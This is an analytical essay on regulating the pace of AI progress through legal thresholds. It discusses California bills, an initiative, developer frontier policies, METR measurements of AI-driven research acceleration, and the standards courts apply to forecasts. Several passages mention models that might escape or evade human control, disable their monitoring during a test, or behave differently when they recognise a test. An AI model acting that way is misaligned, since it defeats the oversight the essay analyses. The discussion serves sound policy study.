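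## The view that law should set thresholds on the trajectory of AI progress

A legislature can avoid much of the argument about imminence by making rules before anyone claims an emergency. It could decide now, for example, that a frontier developer must accept outside audits once its research runs at twice its earlier speed, and must slow down if the research gets much faster than that. Officials would later have to prove how fast the research was going, but not that a catastrophe was near.

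### Regulating a risk before it becomes an emergency

Most safety law already sets thresholds that apply without proof of imminent harm. A driver who passes a school at 90 miles an hour breaks the law even if the road is empty. Rob Reich, a Stanford professor who advised California on AI, complained that a frontier developer's cafeteria gets more oversight than its models, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). A health inspector can order that cafeteria to fix its refrigerator without showing that anyone is about to fall ill.

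American courts generally uphold an economic regulation if the legislature had a rational basis for it, which is much easier to show than imminence. Licensing rules that burden speech must meet a higher standard, but Mark and Scher found no imminence requirement there either.

Setting the threshold in advance also reduces the danger of abuse. An official has less room to use a forecast as a pretext if legislators chose the threshold before anyone knew which company would reach it. But the legislators, rather than the official, might then make the mistake of forbidding a rate of progress that is perfectly safe.

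### Precaution and the duty to prevent harm

Some lawyers think that governments have a duty to regulate AI this early. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, start from the precautionary principle, which holds that if delay could have irreversible results, a government should not postpone preventive measures merely because the science is uncertain. They regard this as a general principle of international law, and by combining it with the human right to life they conclude that states must act to reduce the risk that AI will cause human extinction. Experts disagree about the size of that risk, but Druzin and colleagues think it is enough that experts generally agree it is not zero.

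International courts have not gone that far. In a 2010 dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over pulp mills, the International Court of Justice accepted that precaution might help judges interpret a treaty, but it refused to shift the burden of proof to Uruguay. The right to life is also an uncertain basis, because the European Court of Human Rights looks for a "real and imminent" risk to life, and the argument was supposed to avoid that imminence test.

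The American law professor Cass Sunstein made a more basic objection in *Laws of Fear* (2005), arguing that a strong precautionary principle forbids every option because regulation also carries risks. A pause on AI might delay a cure for a disease, so a government that had to avoid every serious risk could neither permit AI research nor pause it. Druzin and colleagues could reply that delaying a cure would not end humanity. That is a good reason to worry more about extinction, but knowing only that the chance of it is above zero does not help a legislature choose between an audit and a ban, or decide what rate of progress is too fast.

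A state's duty not to let its territory be a source of harm to others is better established. In the *Corfu Channel* case (1949), the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible after mines in its waters damaged two British warships, because Albania must have known about the mines and had not warned anyone. Those mines were already in place, so the case is weak authority for a danger that is still developing. But public reports on the speed of AI research would make it harder for a government to claim later that it did not know of the danger.

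### California's proposals to limit self-improvement

On 18 November 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom released the recommendations described in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies, and independent testers would check models from training to deployment. Officials could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, and could cap the development and use of RSI before one occurred.

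The governor's office says the cap is meant to reduce the risk of catastrophic harm, but its recommendations do not include a speed, a share of research or a test result at which the cap would begin. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI praised the recommendations for including a ban on RSI, according to Newsroom America. A ban would apply from the first day, whereas officials with the power to impose a cap might set it at zero or never set one. If a statute left that choice open, Klaassen and Frazier could object, as they do to kill switches, that it is unclear when officials would use the power.

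In *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*, Saxena (2026) reported on 26 November that Newsom wanted quick action on AI safety bills. His successor, Xavier Becerra, promised to pursue legislation after taking office in January.

The Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which State Senator Josh Becker introduced on 7 December with the support of Attorney General Rob Bonta, comes closer to a trajectory threshold. CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026) describes its rules as "speed limits". Leading developers would publish monthly reports on how they divide their computing power among research, risk reduction and serving customers, and independent evaluators would verify the figures.

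Press accounts of the limits differ. The San Francisco Focal's *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) describes standing rules. The largest developers could use only a certain share of their computing power for AI that builds more capable AI, and would have to wait before using a new model internally to train others. The state's Office of Emergency Services would adjust both limits every quarter. The same outlet's report the next day, *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026), describes powers that depend on a finding. If AI was advancing at an accelerating pace that could threaten security or developers' control of their systems, the office could limit frontier research, restrict the use of AI to automate that research, delay the internal use of new models, or make developers devote a minimum share of their computing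 power to reducing risk. Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* (2026) adds that officials would first have to consider less burdensome options.

A standing limit would not require officials to prove that AI progress was accelerating. If the limit depended on a finding, they would have to show both that progress was accelerating and that the pace could threaten control. They would not need to say when harm would occur, but they would still be forecasting.

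The two standing limits would also work differently. A cap on the share of computing power used for self-improvement would still let the total grow. A developer with a million chips and a 20% cap could use 200,000 of them. If it bought two million more, it could use 600,000, unless the office lowered the share. A waiting period restricts the feedback loop more directly. The fictional developer needs four months for each equal gain in capability. If each gain requires a new model, and each model must wait two months before helping to build the next, the cycle lengthens to six months and the pace falls from 3× to 2×. A two-month wait would allow at most six generations of models a year, however fast the research became.

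Becker said the bill would apply to the five labs moving fastest, without naming them. This would give the fifth-fastest lab a reason to slow down and escape the rules, which is presumably a good outcome, but the rules would then apply to the sixth. A separate bill by State Senator Jerry McNerney would temporarily stop all development of RSI. According to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026), the package also includes emergency shutdown plans.

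### An initiative on capability expansions

A year earlier, a private citizen had drafted a detailed scheme for California voters to consider. Oldham (2026), in *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, proposed a state commission with two main powers. It could issue emergency orders against catastrophic harm, and it would receive advance notice of every "capability expansion", which it could sometimes delay. The act would apply to large companies that did substantial frontier research in California and controlled a sufficiently capable model. Until the commission set its own standard, a model would qualify in any of three ways:

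- its training used more than 10²⁶ computing operations
- it passed at least three of five professional licensing exams, such as those for law and medicine
- it could work on complex tasks for more than 48 hours without human help

These are level thresholds. The interim definition of a capability expansion relied more on change. Among other things, a company would have to give notice if it did any of the following:

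- trained or deployed a system with more than 10²⁶ operations, or with over 50% more computing power than its previous best system, whichever was lower
- improved by at least 20% on any of several named benchmarks
- gained more than five million new California users within six months
- let a system work for more than 24 hours without a human checking in
- enabled any self-modification, self-replication or recursive self-improvement

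Most of these criteria measure the size of a step, not its speed. A company that increased its computing power by 60% once in five years would have to give notice, as would one that did so every month. Only the rule about new users includes a period of time. However, the permanent definition could have covered speed, because the commission had to update it within 90 days if "capability trajectories" showed that it was missing important increases.

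The benchmark rule had a simpler flaw. If a 20% improvement means a fifth more than the old score, a model that already scores above about 83% can never trigger the rule, because it would need to score over 100%. The best models had already passed 83% on MMLU, a general knowledge test that the initiative named as a benchmark. The commission could designate newer tests, but the original list would have missed much of the important progress.

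A company whose safety plan the commission had certified could go ahead 14 days after giving notice unless it received an emergency order. An uncertified company had to wait 45 days, and the commission could then delay it by up to 180 more. To impose this longer delay, the commission had to find that the company's plan was seriously inadequate, that this created a material risk of harm, and that a certified competitor had shown how to do better. It also had to find the delay necessary to stop the company from getting ahead of safer competitors.

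Oldham expressly barred the commission from using delay orders to hold back the whole industry, so these orders would restrain careless companies but not a general acceleration. If every developer automated its research at the same speed with equally poor safeguards, the commission could not use these orders against any of them. It could require approval for a class of high-risk expansions, but the text does not explain how that power would fit with the ban on delaying the whole industry.

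The initiative reserved imminence for emergency orders, its most drastic remedy, and used a much lower threshold for notice. To issue an emergency order, the commission needed substantial evidence of a "clear and present danger" of catastrophic harm, imminent loss of human control, or deliberate evasion of required safety controls. Under the interim definition, catastrophic harm included an event that had killed ten people or was "imminently likely" to do so. An order would take effect at once but lapse after 14 days unless the commission held a hearing and extended it, for up to 60 days. A company could get a first court hearing within 72 hours of filing.

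The Legislative Analyst's Office's *A.G. File No. 2025-034* (2026) estimated that the commission would cost tens of millions of dollars a year and that the companies would pay most of it. A company that expanded in defiance of an order could lose up to 20% of its California revenue for the period. The Attorney General of California's *Regulates Certain Large Artificial Intelligence (AI) Companies* (2026) gave Oldham the official title and summary that supporters need before they can collect signatures. But the initiative had not become law by mid-November, when Newsom's office presented emergency shutdown authority as a new idea.

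### Bans without a trigger

Two proposals in Congress would restrict AI regardless of how fast it progresses. On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and other lawmakers unveiled a bill that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Representative Ro Khanna is planning a narrower bill, the Human Control Over AI Act. According to Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, it would outlaw self-improving AI, with criminal penalties, until the federal government has safeguards in place.

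A ban removes arguments about when the state may intervene, but officials must still recognise what it forbids. Perhaps nobody will know that a training run will produce superintelligence until it has finished, so a ban on superintelligence needs an earlier, more measurable limit to prevent it. A trajectory threshold permits research until something worrying happens. Khanna's ban would instead forbid research until something reassuring happened, so those who wanted the work to continue would bear the burden of proof, which Druzin and colleagues' argument seems to support.

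### Speed limits in developers' own policies

Developers wrote trajectory thresholds for themselves before legislators took up the idea. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 had two tests for the most serious tier of self-improvement. A model would meet the first, a level threshold, if it could work as a superhuman research scientist. It would meet the second, a trajectory threshold, if it produced a generational improvement, such as the one from OpenAI's o1 to its o3, in a fifth of the time such progress took in 2024, and kept that up for several months. OpenAI said it would halt further development at that tier until it had specified adequate safeguards.

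Anthropic's threshold is lower, at twice the company's fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework referred to AI progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" but gave no number. If the fictional developer's first quarter is the baseline for both numerical limits, its current pace of 3× exceeds Anthropic's but not OpenAI's. If AI had already doubled the developer's pace before that quarter, the current pace would be six times the original and exceed both limits. A statute would therefore have to define the baseline as carefully as the multiple.

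A legal threshold would also have to specify how much of the acceleration AI must have caused. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports that METR attributed 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI assistance, with substantial uncertainty. If the pace doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone raised the pace to only 1.8× its earlier level. That would not meet a rule requiring AI itself to double the pace, but it would meet one requiring the pace to double with AI as the main cause.

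METR also reported that Anthropic had redacted the most useful evidence for its estimate because it might help competitors copy the company's techniques. Under a voluntary policy, a company can keep such evidence from the public. It can also rewrite the policy on its own, as all three of these developers have done. Under a statute, officials and judges could examine the evidence in private, and the company could not change a threshold it was close to reaching.

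### When each threshold would apply

The fictional developer's share of research done by AI and its pace of progress would meet different thresholds at different times:

| Threshold | Type | When the developer first meets it |
|---|---|---|
| AI does half of research tasks unaided | Level | Quarter 3 |
| AI does 90% of research tasks unaided | Level | Not yet |
| Pace reaches 2× | Trajectory | Quarter 3 |
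| Pace stays at 2× or more for two quarters | Trajectory | Quarter 4 |
| Pace is on course to reach 5× within two quarters | Trajectory | Quarter 4 |
| Pace reaches 5× | Trajectory | Quarter 6, if growth continues |

The last two rows assume that the pace keeps growing by half each quarter. Starting from quarter 3, that growth would take the developer from 2× to 4.5× within two quarters, just below the limit. Starting from quarter 4, it would take the developer from 3× to 6.75× over the same period, which is above the limit.

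Neither type is always earlier, as the first and third rows show. The main advantage of a trajectory threshold is that it accounts for how little time may be left. Suppose legislators think models become dangerous at a certain level of capability, and they set a level threshold one step below it. At the developer's speed in quarter 1, a step takes 12 months, so the threshold gives a year's warning. At its speed in quarter 4, the threshold gives four months, and less if the developer is still accelerating.

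The safety margin should therefore grow with the pace:

margin = pace × response time

If responding takes four months, a threshold must sit a third of a step below the dangerous level when progress runs at one step per year, a full step below at three steps per year, and two and a quarter steps below at 6.75. If progress speeds up, a level threshold that was cautious when legislators wrote it can be useless two years later, even if they were right about which level is dangerous.

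Trajectory thresholds can also miss dangerous models. A developer that never accelerated would never meet one, but it might still build a dangerous model after enough years. If the fictional developer fell back to 1× in quarter 5, a rule about speed would stop applying to it, even though its models would be no less capable than before. A sensible statute would therefore use both kinds of threshold.

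Raising the evaluator's estimate of the probability of catastrophe from 20% to 90% would not change any of the dates in the table. This is convenient for officials, who could act without first agreeing on that probability. But a rule based on speed alone ignores how likely catastrophe is, which a sensible person would want to consider.

### Matching the remedy to the evidence

Speed is weak evidence that a catastrophe will happen, but it is good evidence that a regulator's knowledge will soon be out of date. It therefore best supports duties that produce better information at little cost. A statute might increase its demands in stages:

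| Evidence | Duty |
|---|---|
| The company develops frontier models | Monthly reports on computing power and the pace of research |
| The pace reaches 2× | Independent audit of how the company controls its research agents |
| The pace stays at 2× or more for two quarters, mainly because of AI | Waiting periods between models and a limit on computing power for automated research |
| The pace remains high, and a model fails a control test or the company refuses an audit | Pause in training more capable models |

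The fictional developer would have had to report from the start, undergo an audit at the end of quarter 3, and slow down at the end of quarter 4. Nothing in its figures would justify a pause. A pause would require evidence about a model, for instance that it disabled its monitoring during a test.

The early stages would also make the last one faster, because auditors who already knew the company's systems could identify a dangerous training run and check that it had stopped much sooner than officials who were new to them.

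Mistakes would also do less harm. An unnecessary audit takes up some engineers' time, while an unnecessary pause could delay useful research by months. As a further protection, Oldham's initiative required the commission to reduce the company's duties in proportion if the harms the commission had predicted did not occur. A speed rule could similarly loosen its limits each time auditors found that the company had its models under control.

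### Noise, gaming and definitions

Any measure of research speed will contain errors. Suppose that in any quarter there is a 10% chance of wrongly finding that a developer has doubled its pace. Over eight quarters, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.9⁸, or about 57%. If the rule requires the same result two quarters in a row, the chance falls to about 6%. This assumes the errors are independent, which they would not be if the same faulty benchmark caused them each time. Waiting for a second result also allows more progress before the rule applies. In quarter 4, the fictional developer makes as much progress in three months as it would have made in nine at its original pace.

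Companies could also arrange their work to stay below a limit. Two 49% increases in computing power, one after the other, produce a total increase of 122%, though neither exceeds the initiative's 50% limit. The initiative's permanent definition had to account for the cumulative effect of small changes, but the interim one did not. A developer could also delay testing a model so that its gains appeared to arrive more slowly, or classify research on more capable models as safety work. Verified reports on computing power would make such evasion harder, because chips are easier to track than research ideas. But a developer that found a much more efficient training method could still speed up its progress without using more chips.

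Limits on RSI itself depend heavily on the definition. The governor's office describes it as a model designing its successor "without human input", so a developer could have one employee approve each design and argue that the rule did not apply. A measure of speed would be harder to avoid because it would not depend on who approved the designs. But a very broad definition of RSI would cover an engineer who used a chatbot to correct a few lines of training code. Jackson's *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement* considers how to separate routine AI development from true RSI, and which arrangements call for stronger safeguards.

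### Whether speed is itself a danger

Fast progress is not in itself a harm, and a legal limit on it could delay improvements in safety. A developer might, for example, double its pace because it had learned to make models more reliable. Legislators can base speed limits for cars on evidence from millions of crashes that faster cars kill more people. They have no such record for AI research, so they would have to choose a limit largely by judgement.

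The best argument for setting a threshold anyway is that oversight takes time. If a safety evaluation takes three months and a new model appears every four, testers can just about keep up. If a new model appears every two months, they will fall further behind with each one, however well-behaved the models are. Legislators could therefore base the limit on how long competent testing takes, without knowing the speed at which a catastrophe becomes likely. Senator Josh Becker's *Senator Becker introduces first-of-its-kind AI pacing legislation to protect consumers* (2026) seems to reflect a similar idea, since it presents the bill as a way for safety to keep pace with innovation. This argument supports slowing developers down to the speed of evaluation, but the state could also address the problem by paying for faster evaluation.

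### Whether a cap would help rivals

A speed limit would hold back only the companies it covered. Suppose the fictional developer, at 3×, must return to 2× for six months while an equally advanced rival continues at 3×. The developer completes one step and the rival one and a half, so the rival gains half a step, or two months' work at its own speed. If the rival instead keeps accelerating by half each quarter, it completes about 2.8 steps and ends up more than three months' work ahead at its new speed. Faster acceleration in AI research strengthens the case for a cap, but it also increases how much a developer loses by obeying one that its rivals do not.

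A developer might avoid a state law by moving its research to another state, and a federal law would solve most of this problem within the United States. Newsom has asked Congress to adopt California's framework or treat it as a minimum. Oldham's initiative would have covered only companies with substantial frontier research in California, so a developer could have escaped it by moving that research elsewhere. The Legislative Analyst's Office noted that companies might change their research and investment plans in response to the initiative.

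No American legislature can cap a Chinese developer's research. Congress could let the American limit loosen if foreign research passed a stated speed, which would make the law less burdensome to obey. But American officials would have to estimate that speed without monthly reports or auditors, and the companies under the cap would have an incentive to tell officials that foreign rivals were catching up.

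## Whether AI progress trends predict danger well enough

A trend-based warning combines three inferences: that AI progress is accelerating, that it will continue to accelerate, and that this will lead to harm. A law that orders an audit when research doubles in speed needs only the first, but a shutdown order needs all three, whether the government says that danger is near or that its last chance to act is passing. The evidence that progress has accelerated is fairly good, but the evidence for the other two is weaker.

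### Whether progress is accelerating

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which rates a model by the length of the tasks it can do, measured in the time they take people. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, and records how long they take. It then runs a model six times on each task and fits a curve relating its success rate to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that the horizon describes the difficulty of a task, not how long a model can work alone, and that most jobs are messier than METR's self-contained tasks.

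In November 2025 Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, reached about 12 hours. But *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the later figure. METR had few long tasks and had often guessed how long people would need for them. In March METR (2026) reported that correcting one modelling mistake had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. By May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Joel Becker, a METR researcher, said in Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* that the staff were "increasingly nervous" about the measurements they published.

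The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the individual values. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, although a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons themselves wrong by a factor of 2.3. A court might therefore find it easier to apply a threshold based on how fast the horizons grow than one based on how long they are, even if both used the same data.

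A steady doubling time is exponential growth, so acceleration means that the doubling time gets shorter. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated it at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. But equal multiples of human time may not be equal steps in difficulty. The statistician Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take people two minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30 minutes. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The real pace of progress can therefore change while the doubling time stays constant.

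The research group Epoch AI tested for acceleration more directly in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026). It fitted eight curves, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity on a particular date, to four measures of capability. It fitted each curve to earlier results only, then checked how well the curve predicted later ones, mainly over the next six months. Progress had sped up on three of the measures: Epoch's general capabilities index, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematical ability. Two straight lines described these three best, one for older models and a steeper one for reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. Progress among the reasoning models was two to three times as fast.

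That pattern does not by itself support a warning about self-improvement. Developers may have found a better method once, after which progress continued at a faster but steady pace. The three measures also concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and developers can easily train models by rewarding correct ones. The fourth measure, which allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

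The most recent results point to further gains. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on Epoch's index in November, above what the earlier trend for reasoning models predicted. That month METR also published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a new set of tests that includes much longer tasks and some that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

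Computing power is easier to track, but it becomes a poorer measure of progress as training methods improve. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) placed models and tests on a single scale to compare models that had never been given the same test, and estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations using about 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations a year later. A law that covered only models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations would not cover the newer model, although it was just as capable.

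Another possible measure is pretraining loss, which is how badly a language model predicts text before developers refine it with reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches it to solve problems and write code. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published his company's loss figures and proposed that developers adopt common limits based partly on loss. Each developer would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan published Anthropic's figures in reply but raised three objections, which oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) summarises. He argued that loss doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning, that companies can shift the number by changing how they train or test, and that a cap on loss could push them towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

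The figures support the first objection. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both had a loss of about 0.904, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but also a lower score (137 against 149). A legal limit set between those two losses would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

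Faster progress supports a warning about RSI only if AI is causing it. The best evidence on that comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over eleven weeks, METR staff held about fifteen interviews at the company and examined its internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main results:

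| Estimate | Pace since October 2025, compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Central estimate for Anthropic's models | 1.9× |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5× to 2.8× |
| Range across different ways of analysing the data | 1.1× to 2.9× |
| Models from all developers | 1.4× |

A figure of 1.1× would mean almost no change, and 2.9× would mean nearly a tripling. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3× or 3×. It suggests that the result across all developers may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or because Anthropic's models are less specialised in doing well on tests.

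The interval also extends well to either side of 2×, the threshold in Anthropic's policy. In August the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) contrasts this with the private version of the same report, in which Anthropic thought it plausible that it had passed 2×. METR calculated 1.97× from one of the indicators in the private version. If a statute had required an audit at 2×, the company could have denied that the statute applied, and a regulator would have struggled to prove otherwise.

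Outsiders who see only released models will tend to see less acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that the results from public models could also fit a single jump followed by a return to the old pace. Including recent internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7× to 1.9× and made that interpretation much harder to defend.

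Companies and journalists often cite the share of code that AI writes, but it is a poor measure of research speed. The share cannot exceed 100%, so a company where AI already writes 95% of the code could double its research speed with hardly any change in the share. The share can also rise without any gain in speed if models write long-winded code or programs nobody would have bothered to write by hand. The amount of code is also a poor measure. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. But by Amdahl's law, even instant coding would only double the output of researchers who used to spend half their time on it.

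Research also needs computing power for experiments, which faster coding does not supply. Cotra uses a simple economic model to work backwards from METR's result to the gain in labour. New algorithms are only one source of progress, so to double the overall pace, Anthropic must find them perhaps two to three times as fast. If experiments and labour matter about equally, the gain in labour must be the square of that, roughly four to nine times. Because easy ideas run out sooner when research speeds up, Cotra suggests that the gain is now about tenfold, though she considers this very uncertain. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelvefold.

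Such reports need checking. When METR ran a trial in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools than without them (confidence interval 2% to 39%), although they believed the tools were making them faster. In a February 2026 update, METR (2026) thought the tools probably were speeding programmers up by then, but could not say by how much, partly because it had cut participants' pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which affected who took part. Reviewing Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) also found that a survey of the company's staff provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse.

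METR's conclusion that AI causes most of the acceleration rests largely on evidence that Anthropic redacted, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement on the point that matters most for recursive self-improvement.

### Whether the trend will continue

Even a well-measured trend gives very different dates for reaching a threshold depending on the growth rate. Suppose that in February 2026 a legislature had set a level threshold at tasks that take a skilled person a month, or about 167 working hours. Opus 4.6 had just reached 12 hours, which is log₂(167/12), or 3.8, doublings below that threshold. METR's long-run data give a doubling time of about seven months, and its more recent data about four. The table also includes tasks that take a year, or 2,000 hours, which are 7.4 doublings away.

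| Doubling time | Month-long tasks | Year-long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | May 2027 | July 2028 |
| 7 months | April 2028 | May 2030 |

For month-long tasks, the two dates are eleven months apart. A government that needed four months to respond would have to start by January 2027 on the faster trend, but could wait until December 2027 on the slower one.

Uncertainty about the starting point widens the range. If Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 66 hours, the top of its confidence interval, the faster trend would have crossed the month-long threshold in July 2026. If the true figure was 5.3 hours, the slower trend would not cross it until December 2028.

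Both rows assume a constant doubling time. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, models reach month-long tasks in March 2027, only two months earlier than in the table, and year-long tasks in November 2027, eight months earlier. The formula gives an infinite horizon by June 2029, so it is unreliable that far ahead. METR found in March 2025 that a plain exponential curve fitted its data much better than a curve of this kind. A year later, Epoch found that several accelerating curves predicted new results about as well as its pair of straight lines, so it could not settle on a growth rate.

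Past forecasts have been wrong in both directions. Greenblatt had seen reasonably strong arguments that models might reach an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. GPT-5 reached two hours and 17 minutes, about eight months behind at that year's doubling time. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of runaway AI progress, predicted a score of 85% on the programming test SWE-bench by the end of August 2025. In *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a thread on the forum LessWrong, a commenter noted that the best score was still 75%.

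The next forecasts underestimated the pace of progress. In January 2026, Cotra guessed that the horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year, with a 20% chance of exceeding about 40 hours. By early March, Cotra thought this was much too conservative. If the horizon doubled every four months from 12 hours in February, it would be about 78 hours by the end of December. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and METR's staff had not expected a substantial acceleration. Mowshowitz now thinks events are several months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, which had looked too fast in 2025.

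These forecasters all got the direction of progress right but its timing wrong, often by several months. Such errors would matter little to a legislature deciding whether to pay for inspectors, but an error of eight months could easily decide a case under a rule that allowed a shutdown only within 90 days of a catastrophe.

### From faster research to harm

Faster research would cause harm indirectly, if faults in the models compounded from one generation to the next until people lost control. Time horizons and capability indexes are evidence of how capable a model is, but not of whether it would try to escape or whether its developer would catch the attempt.

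The acceleration could also end before it became dangerous. Computing power could limit it, though there is little sign of that yet, since Bogaart and colleagues report that the amount of new AI computing capacity is doubling every nine months. Labour could also limit it. Cotra points out that each new idea takes more work to find than the last, so AI has to help researchers more and more just to keep progress at its present speed. METR observed no bottleneck or sharply diminishing returns at Anthropic that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis.

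Research judgement may be the most important limit. Choosing a promising direction is harder to automate than writing code, because it can take months to find out whether the choice was right. Models did poorly when METR asked them to design evaluations, which suggests that people still contribute something valuable. But critics could have said the same about programming a few years ago.

If safeguards worked, faster AI progress would not necessarily mean more danger. A developer that could reliably detect and stop a misbehaving model might use it to do research very quickly without losing control. Pachocki's proposal depends on this possibility, because it ties further progress to better monitoring. The agent incidents of 2026 are evidence that safeguards sometimes fail, but not that they must fail catastrophically. Tests that find no problem have become less reassuring. Bengio and colleagues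 report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed until after release.

The importance of these other links is easy to see with numbers. Suppose the evaluator of the fictional developer reached the 20% estimate by multiplying three judgements:

- a 60% chance that the acceleration continues
- a 50% chance that it then produces models able to evade human control
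- a 67% chance that safeguards fail and a catastrophe follows

If better measurements made continued acceleration certain, the estimate would rise only to about 33%. Proof that the developer's safeguards worked could bring it close to zero, and a failed control test could raise it more than another year of test scores would. A regulator with limited money should therefore spend much of it on testing whether people can control the models, rather than on measuring more precisely how fast they improve.

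Policymakers face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma" because AI improves quickly, while evidence about its risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Governments that act too early may entrench measures that do not work, but those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. Bengio and colleagues think progress could plausibly slow down, continue at its recent rate or accelerate dramatically by 2030. Their report makes no specific policy recommendations, and it supports neither waiting until the science is settled nor treating a trend as proof of catastrophe.

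### What a court would ask of a forecast

Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, an expert may give an opinion in U.S. federal court only if the side that called the expert shows it is more likely than not that the opinion rests on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court listed factors a judge may consider, including whether anyone has tested the method, its known or potential error rate, and whether other scientists have reviewed it and generally accept it. Judges often relax the rules of evidence when they consider a preliminary injunction, but these factors still affect how much they trust a witness.

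The measurements of acceleration would do fairly well. METR publishes its method, data and code, and outsiders such as Fithian and ErnestScribbler have reanalysed its results. Epoch tested its curves on results that had not been used to fit them, so it could calculate how far off the predictions were up to a year ahead. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) tested six forecasting methods similarly, using older results to predict later ones that were already known. An expert who forecast the next six months of test scores could tell a judge how wrong such forecasts had usually been.

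Nobody can calculate an error rate for forecasts of an AI catastrophe, because no such catastrophe has happened. A good record in predicting test scores would not supply one. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), an electrician with lung cancer blamed chemicals at work, and his experts relied partly on studies in which researchers had injected infant mice with huge doses. The Supreme Court held that a judge may exclude an opinion when there is "too great an analytical gap" between it and the data. A developer's lawyers would make the same objection to an expert who predicted the loss of human control from a graph of research speed.

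California's courts apply a similar rule, which matters for the nonprofits' suit in San Francisco. In *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California* (2012), a small dental implant company with annual profits of about $100,000 claimed that it had lost hundreds of millions of dollars in future profits. Its expert assumed that the company would have grown like the market leaders because its product was just as innovative. The California Supreme Court held that the trial judge was right to exclude this forecast as speculation. The nonprofits have stronger evidence because they can show actual growth in AI capabilities, but they would still need a reason to think that this growth will continue and become dangerous.

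Plaintiffs would find independent data the hardest to get. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its assessment, but it relied on Anthropic's data, and Anthropic decided what METR could publish. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three public measures: how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic also plans to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. Plaintiffs could ask a judge to order Anthropic to disclose the underlying records under a confidentiality order, so their own experts could check METR's conclusions.

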